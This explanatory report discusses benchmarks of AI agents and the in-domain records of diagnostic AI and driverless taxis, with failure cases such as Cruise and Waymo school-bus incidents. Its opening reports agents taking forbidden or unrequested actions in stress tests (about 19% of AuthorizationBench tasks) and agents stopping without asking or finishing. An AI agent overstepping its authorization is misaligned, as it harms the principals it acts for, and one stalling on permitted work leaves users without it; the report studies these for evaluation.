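These results seem to contradict the high overstep rates in other tests. This may be partly because SteerBench-Work asks models to judge actions, and models seem more cautious when judging than when acting. But the same model can also make both errors. In DelegationBench's judging test, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where most would have acted. Flash-Lite's figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. Making a model more cautious in every case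 would therefore reduce the first error but increase the second. To reduce both, the model has to get better at distinguishing cases where it should act from cases where it should hold back.

An agent that stops without asking can be almost as unhelpful as one that refuses. In UnderSpecBench, the model Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness, but in only 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. In OpenCode, it often stopped after writing a plan or doing a trial run, which left the task undone and the user with no question to answer. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's harness did better because it gave the model a specific tool for asking the user. If so, other developers could easily add such a tool.

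An agent can ask a good question and still not act if the reply, such as a manager's tap on "approve", doesn't answer it. After some of the DelegationBench runs that ended in a question, the agent received a fixed reply telling it to go ahead. It acted in 117 of 120 cases where it had asked a plain yes-or-no question about permission, but in only a third of cases where it had asked about timing.

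### From test results to everyday use

The 19.2% from AuthorizationBench is not the chance that an agent will overstep in ordinary use, because the tasks began as known failures and all of them put the agent under pressure. Qu and colleagues went further in selecting for temptation, keeping a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent fell into more of its traps than a scripted cautious one. Their follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), builds scenarios to bring out overstepping and found it in 19.51% of tasks. The close match with AuthorizationBench is a coincidence, since both rates depend on how tempting the researchers made the tasks.

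Estimating how often an agent would overstep in everyday use also requires knowing how often it gets tasks like those in AuthorizationBench. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a week and 1 in 50 is of this kind. At the average rate, it would overstep about once every two and a half weeks. If 1 in 5 tasks were of this kind, it would overstep almost four times a week. Both proportions are hypothetical, and the true one surely differs between a bank and a household.

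The tests can also miss oversteps. AuthorizationBench counts only the forbidden actions on each task's list, so other actions the principal would object to are not counted. Its runs last about five minutes and at most 35 turns, which is too short to show problems that build up over days of work. The rates are more useful for comparing agents on the same tasks, or for checking whether a new version has become worse.

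Comparisons still depend on where the testers drew the boundary, and people disagree about that. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human checker thought this went beyond the instruction, while the model acting as judge classed the extra details as harmless context. Qu and colleagues also had a person check 50 runs, and that person agreed with only about three quarters of the oversteps that their automatic rules had flagged. All of the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

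The three annotators in DelegationBench, all computer science students, chose the same response in only 79 of the 156 scenarios, and two of the three agreed in another 70. They agreed more on whether the agent should act than on what it should do instead of acting. Because there were only three annotators and their backgrounds were similar, their majority view is weak evidence of what users in general want.

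The annotators were also more permissive than the models about actions that nobody had requested. In one pair of scenarios, the agent can move a meeting to 3 p.m. to resolve a clash. All ten models became less willing to do so when the user had said only "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." Most annotators would still have let the agent move the meeting. Some managers would be grateful for that and others would be furious, so no single answer key will be right for all of them.

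## Measured performance inside the domain: medicine and driverless taxis

Researchers built the tests of AI agents from tasks likely to lead an agent into a mistake. The records of diagnostic software and driverless taxis instead come from patients and trips inside a domain chosen because the system was likely to do well there. The results are mostly very good, but they reflect that choice as well as the system's ability.

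### An eye test without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the results until the trial ended.

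Ten primary-care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes in the first half of 2017 to test IDx-DR. The system had to identify patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease, who should see a specialist about treatment. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed an eye before, took the pictures for it after four hours of training. Expert photographers then photographed the same patients with equipment that captured more than twice as much of the retina, and three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those images.

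IDx-DR's *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that it flagged, was 87.2%. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease that it cleared, was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets agreed with the FDA, which were 85% and 82.5%. IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 patients with the disease, but it flagged all 16 who had the most advanced form. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies, of different patients, in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes by hand averaged between 33% and 73% sensitivity against the same grading standard.

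The device is for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone with past retinal surgery or laser treatment. Excluding them makes medical sense, because people with such symptoms should see a specialist whatever the software finds, but it also means that the 87.2% figure doesn't apply to them.

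A separate algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they aren't, the operator gets three attempts, then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and gets three more. IDx-DR still couldn't read the photographs of 33 of the 852 patients whom the Wisconsin centre had graded. Ten of the 33 had the disease, but the headline sensitivity excludes them. If a clinic sends all 33 to a specialist, the screening programme finds 183 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 88%. If nobody follows them up, it finds 173, or 83%.

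The patients missing from the analysis weren't a random sample either. Of these patients, 48% had cloudy or ungradable lenses, against 10% of the rest. Some were missing because the specialist grading was incomplete, not because of the software. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if IDx-DR had been wrong about every missing patient, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the trial's lower sensitivity to a stricter reference standard, less skilled photography and a less selected group of patients. A buyer relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 6 patients in the trial, but it missed 25.

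Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. These weren't errors by its own standard, because it tests only for diabetic retinopathy. But a patient who is told that the eye test was clear may not realize that it didn't rule out other eye diseases.

### Eye screening since the trial

The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the device, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The company accepts contractual liability for the device's readings. The number of clinics is not evidence of accuracy. To learn how often the device misses disease in those clinics, specialists would have to examine patients it had cleared.

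A rival system, EyeArt, has better evidence from ordinary patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites an evaluation on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme, in which EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.7% for retinopathy that needs a referral. Because the episodes were consecutive, nobody picked out the easy cases. This doesn't mean EyeArt is better than IDx-DR, since a less strict reference standard would also raise the figure.

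The same paper describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which an autonomous eye test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. Higher completion may matter more than a few points of sensitivity, because fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If 200 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, and half of all patients go to a specialist who never misses it, the specialist finds 100 cases. A device with 87% sensitivity that tests everyone during a routine visit finds 174. The patients it identifies still have to see a specialist afterwards.

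Newer systems are limited to much the same patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the system AEYE-DS on more than 1,200 people with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The domain also includes the equipment. IDx-DR's successor, LumineticsGo, works with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study that its maker ran at eight practices instead of relying on the 2018 result.

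### Triage by threshold

IDx-DR gives a result for every patient whose photographs it can read. In *triage by threshold*, software gives each scan a risk score, clears the scans below a chosen threshold by itself, and leaves the rest to people. Most screening scans are normal, so even a cautious threshold can save a lot of work. The threshold sets the size of the domain, and people can move it without changing the software.

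AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports one study's figures on how many cancers would be missed as the software's domain widened to include more mammograms. If radiologists had not read the 60% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores, they would have missed none of the cancers that screening found. They would have missed 0.3% of those cancers at 70%, and 2.6% at 80%.

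Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and normally finds 600 cancers. Raising the share cleared from 60% to 70% spares radiologists 10,000 scans but leads to about 2 more missed cancers. Raising it from 70% to 80% spares them another 10,000 scans but leads to about 14 more missed cancers. The first increase therefore spares them more than 5,000 scans for each additional cancer missed, compared with about 700 for the second. Whether either increase is acceptable depends on what the radiologists do with the time. If women wait months for results because radiologists are overstretched, the first increase might well prevent more harm than it causes.

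These percentages cover only cancers that the ordinary screening had found, so they exclude any cancer that both the radiologists and the software missed.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this arrangement with 31,301 women. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the method. Each woman had one screening examination, which was assessed in two ways. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, a program called Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the program's help.

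Transpara cleared 19,917 examinations alone, or 63.6%. The AI process found 228 cancers, and the standard process found 198. Transpara cleared examinations containing 11 cancers that the radiologists in the standard process had found, which is about one in every 1,800 cleared examinations, or 5.6% of the cancers that the standard process found.

The AI process both removed low-risk scans from the radiologists' lists and gave the radiologists help with the rest. Removing scans can only lose cancers, so the extra detections must all have come from the help. Radiologists who read every scan with the program's help might also have found most of the 11. The trial supports the whole process as an alternative to unaided double reading, but it doesn't rule out missed cancers among the unread scans.

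The package also raised the recall rate, the share of women sent for further tests, from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is roughly 220 more women recalled for 30 more cancers found. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this increase stayed within the trial's limit for an acceptable result, while OncoDaily reports that it did not. OncoDaily is probably right, since it gives the limit as a 5% relative difference and the recall rate rose by almost 15%.

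In the figures from AuntMinnie, clearing between 60% and 70% of scans missed at most 0.3% of the cancers. At that rate, less than one cancer would have been missed in Córdoba, rather than 11. The two results come from different patients and perhaps different software, so a hospital can't take a threshold from another study and expect the same number of misses.

Nine of the 11 cases were in digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles, although fewer than half of the women had that kind of scan. A hospital could respond by letting the software clear ordinary mammograms alone and keeping a person involved in reading tomosynthesis scans. That would be a reasonable precaution, but 11 cases are too few to establish it as a rule.

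The count of 11 is also a minimum. The trial's paired design couldn't show how many cancers were found between screening rounds, so the number that both processes missed is unknown.

Other arrangements give the software less or more to decide alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the MASAI trial, in which the same brand of software sorted the examinations but one radiologist still read those with low or intermediate risk. MASAI also found more cancers with less work, so some of the benefit is available even when a radiologist reads every scan. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a scenario in which the software clears the low-risk scans, recalls the women with high-risk ones, and passes only the middle group to people. In that scenario, the workload fell by 49.7% and detection rose slightly. The software's two kinds of solo decision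 carry different risks, because a woman who is wrongly recalled gets further tests that a woman who is wrongly cleared does not.

### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are a harder case because dozens of findings can make one abnormal. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal X-rays from the rest. The table shows seven of these studies. Its last two columns are calculated from the counts in the review.

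| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared by software | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Abnormal X-rays per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, general population | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1.0 |
| South Korea, general population | 5,887 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 7.1 |
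| Netherlands, hospital patients | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% | 20.3 |
| Singapore, hospital patients | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 49.9 |
| United Kingdom, hospital patients | 3,887 | 15.0% | 0.4% | 22.3 |

Judged by the last column alone, the Indian system looks better than the British one, although it is the worse reader. It missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only about 1 in 1,000 of those it cleared was abnormal, because almost nobody X-rayed had anything wrong. The British system missed 0.4% of abnormal X-rays, but 22 in every 1,000 that it cleared were abnormal, because most of the patients were ill.

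The last column still matters to a patient who receives an all-clear, and it depends heavily on who is being tested. Moving software from a visa centre to an emergency department would raise the share of all-clears that are false, even if the software read exactly as well as before.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical use. Their best evidence is their own Moscow study, the only large one to follow a continuous flow of patients in ordinary conditions. In their review, they report that 45% of the Moscow X-rays were abnormal and that none of the 260,058 images the software flagged was a false alarm, but they put the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays at between 1% and 20%. One possible explanation is that they counted every flagged image as truly abnormal. The software also cleared about 315,000 images, of which 290 were abnormal. This result is more informative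 because it doesn't depend on how many of the flagged images were false alarms.

Software that reads chest X-rays misses fewer abnormalities if developers set it to flag more X-rays for people to check. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sensitivity was above 99% but specificity fell to between 28% and 67%. At 28%, people still have to read nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays, so the software saves much less work.

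"Normal" also has no agreed definition. A healthy 25-year-old and a 75-year-old with long-standing lung disease have different normal X-rays, and an expected change after surgery may or may not count as normal. The software can clear fewer scans under a stricter definition, so a looser one widens the domain without anyone having decided to.

Even a correct reading of an X-ray may not show what the patient needs. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who sees the request form can point this out, but software that processes only the image lacks the patient's history and symptoms.

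Performance can also drift after a trial ends, as patients, machines and reporting standards change. Radiologists normally notice errors by rereading one another's work, but that doesn't happen with X-rays the software clears alone. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists check a random sample of these. The sample would have to be large, because at the Moscow rate only about one in 1,000 cleared X-rays is abnormal. If the software's error rate doubled, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a sample of 10,000, the number would rise from about 9 to about 18, which would be easier to detect.

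Without the easy normal scans, radiologists spend the day on difficult ones, which is tiring, and they may lose their sense of what normal looks like. This is Bainbridge's irony again, and Nash and colleagues propose mixing some normal X-rays back into radiologists' lists. For now these effects are theoretical in the UK, where the rules on medical radiation require a human signature on every report.

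### How Waymo counts crashes

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its taxis had been in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been in the same areas, based on the 220 million miles the taxis had driven without a human driver by the end of March. By the end of June the distance had reached 271.3 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction at 95%. It put the reduction at 82% both for crashes with any reported injury and for crashes in which an airbag went off.

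Each percentage compares two rates:

$$\text{Reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{Waymo crashes per million miles}}{\text{human crashes per million miles}}$$

For crashes with any injury, Waymo's rate is 0.67 and the human rate is 3.77, so Waymo's is 82% lower. Waymo's rate comes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The human rate comes from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

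To make the human figures comparable with those for its taxis, Waymo excludes freeways, where the taxis have driven too few miles, and vehicles other than passenger cars. It also gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. A taxi that spends its day in a dense city centre faces more risk than the average car in the county, so an unweighted comparison would be biased against the taxis.

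People also don't report some injury crashes to the police (32%, by NHTSA's estimate), so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. The adjustment is uncertain because the estimate is national and reporting habits vary from place to place. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

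Another easy mistake is to confuse the number of crashes with the number of crashed cars. The police may record a two-car collision as one crash. Waymo counts its own crashed cars, so it has to compare them with crashed human-driven cars. The average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so using the number of crashes instead would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

The size of the reduction depends a good deal on the city. These are the rates for crashes with any reported injury, per million miles:

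| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

Waymo's taxis crash less often in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but so do human drivers, so Waymo's advantage over them looks much smaller in Phoenix. If Waymo drove more of its miles in San Francisco and fewer in Phoenix, its overall percentage reduction in crashes compared with human drivers would improve without any change in how its taxis drive.

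The advantage also varies with the kind of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes between cars over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88. The difference is probably because a careful driver can avoid running a red light but can't do much about the car behind, though Waymo's figures don't separate crashes in which its taxi was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle.

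### Objections to the crash record

Many critics point out that Waymo produces most of the evidence about itself. The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, is by a Waymo team, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% interval, 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 types was significantly more common with Waymo. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

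Waymo replies that the crash reports are public, that it publishes its mileage, and that anyone can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has now done much of that work independently. Its study, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers went through reports from several companies and kept only the crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers.

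Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report takes judgement, but the result leaves plenty of room for error. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes. If the researchers had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's total would still be only 128. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own estimate of 82%.

IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles at that point. These figures include crashes that only damaged property, so they don't contradict the much larger reductions in injuries, but they do suggest that Waymo's advantage is smaller for minor collisions. Part of that difference may be an artefact of the reporting threshold, since a light knock can break an expensive sensor and push the repair bill over it.

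IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage, because companies don't have to report it. Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way. Waymo's good record therefore doesn't show that other companies' robotaxis are as safe.

Another complaint is that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect of replacing the driving that now happens, which includes theirs. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is less useful to a sober, careful person deciding whether to take one. A direct comparison with sober drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody has good data on that. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which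 Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.

Empty taxis could also make the taxis look safer than they are, because fewer people can be hurt in a crash when nobody is inside. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

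Quartz also reports analysts' criticisms that the taxis keep to mapped urban roads and that severe crashes are so rare that the counts are small. The counts are small, but they still support the serious-injury result. Waymo's figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The count could easily have been 1 or 8 by chance, but even 8 would be a reduction of more than 85%.

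Crash counts for a single city can be too small to show whether driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. According to Waymo's June statement, a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles its taxis drove in Atlanta, and the taxis had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had about a 30% chance of having none.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, as Waymo acknowledges. If human drivers on these streets had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would have had 2.7 over the distance Waymo has covered. An equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 7% of the time, so even a record of no fatal crashes would fall a little short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo points to reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation,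 its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a company's simulations of its own software are weaker evidence than results from real roads.

The limit to mapped city streets is harder to overcome, because more driving on the same streets would not remove it. The human benchmark comes from those streets too, which makes the comparison fairer but also confines it to them. Some conditions still differ. The official mileage figures are yearly averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night. If an operator keeps its taxis off the road during a violent storm while people keep driving, only the human figures include driving in the storm.

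Crash statistics also leave out failures that don't end in a collision with the taxi. To match police data, Waymo excludes incidents in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. If a taxi stops in a live lane and another vehicle hits it, the crash is counted, but not if two other drivers collide while swerving around it. Waymo's taxis have also illegally passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, and crash statistics don't include those violations.

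### The people behind the record

Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty, or about one for every 43 cars in its fleet. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most 2.3% of the fleet can be getting help at any moment, so the assistants cannot be driving the fleet remotely.

The staffing figure doesn't show how much the safety record depends on the people who advise the cars. The cars presumably request help in unusual situations, where a wrong move may do the most harm. Human help could therefore account for a larger share of the crashes avoided than of the driving time. The figure also doesn't show how often the cars request help, how often the advice changes what they do, or how often it is wrong.

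Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely, and cites an outside audit which found that its programme follows the industry's best practice. This seems a fair defence of the service. But it also means the 95% is the result of the software, the assistants, the maintenance crews and the managers who decide where and when the cars go, working together. A company that bought the same software but hired half as many assistants would have no crash record of its own to rely on.

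The assistants' workload could change as the service grows. Waymo's taxis now drive more than 4 million miles a week. If 70 assistants were still on duty around the clock, the taxis would drive about 340 miles for each hour an assistant works. If the cars needed help more often in an unfamiliar city, the same staff would have more questions to answer and less time for each, as in the models where several agents share one person.

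### Why the figures stop at the boundary

A success rate inside a domain is an average over the cases that occur there, so it doesn't measure performance on cases the domain excludes. Waymo's figures would be the same whether its software drove well in snow or couldn't drive in snow at all, because none of the five cities gets much snow.

Waymo's figures for city streets neither include its failures on freeways nor predict them. Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo has avoided so far were collisions between vehicles at intersections, which freeways don't have. The taxis could therefore drive well on a freeway and still have a smaller advantage over people there. Freeways also have no traffic lights, cyclists or pedestrians, but a mistake at freeway speed would be more dangerous.

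Results can carry over to a new place if it resembles the old ones. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, said in Waymo's June statement that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions. The Atlanta results support this view, as Waymo's taxis there had 87% fewer injury crashes by the end of June despite different roads and traffic. This is a good reason to expect similar results in another warm city with similar streets, but a much weaker one to expect them in a northern city in winter. By September, Waymo was operating in 14 cities, nine of which the published comparison does not cover.

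In medicine, the clinic is partly responsible for keeping the system within its domain. IDx-DR's sensitivity holds only if someone at the clinic asks patients about symptoms and earlier diagnoses before taking the photographs.

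## Case reports of failures at the boundary

Case reports can show which step went wrong when a system reached its boundary, but not how often that happens. Some failures are much more likely than others to leave a record. For example, a school bus with cameras films each car that passes it illegally, but probably nobody reports a driverless taxi that waits needlessly behind a plastic bag.

Much of the detail about driverless cars comes from recall reports that manufacturers write and file with NHTSA, so the explanations of what went wrong are mostly the companies' own.

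### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi stopped, then started moving again with the woman stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet, according to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report. She survived with serious injuries.

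The taxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it tried to get out of traffic. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor collision, since a car stopped in a lane may cause another crash, but it was the wrong response here. The engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors that led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

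The taxi was following the Level 4 design, which assumes that the system can still assess its situation well enough to choose a safe manoeuvre. This assumption is least reliable after a crash, because whatever made the software misjudge its situation before the impact may still be affecting it.

Cruise recalled its software and estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles, as Fortune (2023) reported. A small fleet might have one such crash in several years. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks if its software had the same fault. So a failure too rare for a company to see in its early years can become regular as the company grows.

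California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also depended on Cruise to explain what had happened. It suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the DMV's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging when they met the morning after the crash.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas have to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's taxis meet such buses on ordinary city streets inside their service area, so no written condition of the domain excludes these encounters. In autumn 2025, the taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past while its lights were still flashing.

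NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in, traces this to a conflict between two aims. Waymo had designed its cars to wait for school buses, but also to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. Both aims were reasonable, and they caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road.

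Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving.

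In January 2026 a car passed another school bus in Austin for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, the bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms extended. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

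The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant gave that answer.

Up to that point, the car had acted as a cautious system should. It had stopped, detected that it might be facing a school bus, and requested help from a person. Waiting would have been safe and legal and would have needed no help, but Waymo had relied on the person being right.

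One precaution would be to require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly answered "no" 2% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so only 0.04% of the time. But they would be looking at the same camera images, so glare or a bad angle could easily mislead both. The car would also wait longer for an answer.

Five other vehicles passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo did. This gives some support to Waymo's argument that human drivers are a poor standard here, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars do better. Showing that would require knowing how many stopped school buses they encounter and how many of those they pass.

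Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another illegal passing in Austin on 25 March. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency said that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

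That doesn't necessarily mean the fix failed at its original purpose. The January car passed the bus after a person gave it a wrong answer, which no change to the rule about obstructing buses would have prevented. The query is meant to identify the causes of the later incidents, and there may well be several.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and not every violation leads to a citation.

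### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that requests rose so sharply that staff fell behind and cars waited in traffic.

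At first, the cars mostly treated the intersections as four-way stops and continued their trips, according to testimony that The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. By evening, they were encountering many more dark traffic lights and sending more requests.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) instead describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. A count of stoppages is more plausible, since the recall Waymo had filed ten days earlier covered only 3,067 cars nationwide, and one car could stop several times in an evening.

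When remote help ran out, people had to retrieve Waymos from the street by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency workers removed at least two of the cars themselves. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

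Staffing that is ample on a normal day can fall short in a blackout because many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time. If they get stuck independently, about 10 need help at any moment, and more than 20 do so less than 0.2% of the time, so 20 assistants seem enough. If a blackout leaves a tenth of the cars needing help at once, those 20 assistants face 100 requests. The blackout is then beyond what the fleet and its staff can handle, even if each intersection is within a single car's domain.

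Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which can prolong the delay. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car separately. He suggests that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. He presents this as speculation, and Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not his explanation.

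Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since changed the system so that it can notify the whole fleet of a regional outage. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars that then encounter dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

This removes the queue for that kind of question, but it also removes a human check when the streets are most confusing. During the December blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. A car programmed to treat dark lights as four-way stops must still detect the officer and obey the officer's signals.

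### A police officer's stop signal

In May 2026 a Waymo car came to an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic, recognised the signal to stop, and stopped before the line. Vehicles crossing in front of it then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. This account comes from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the recall that followed.

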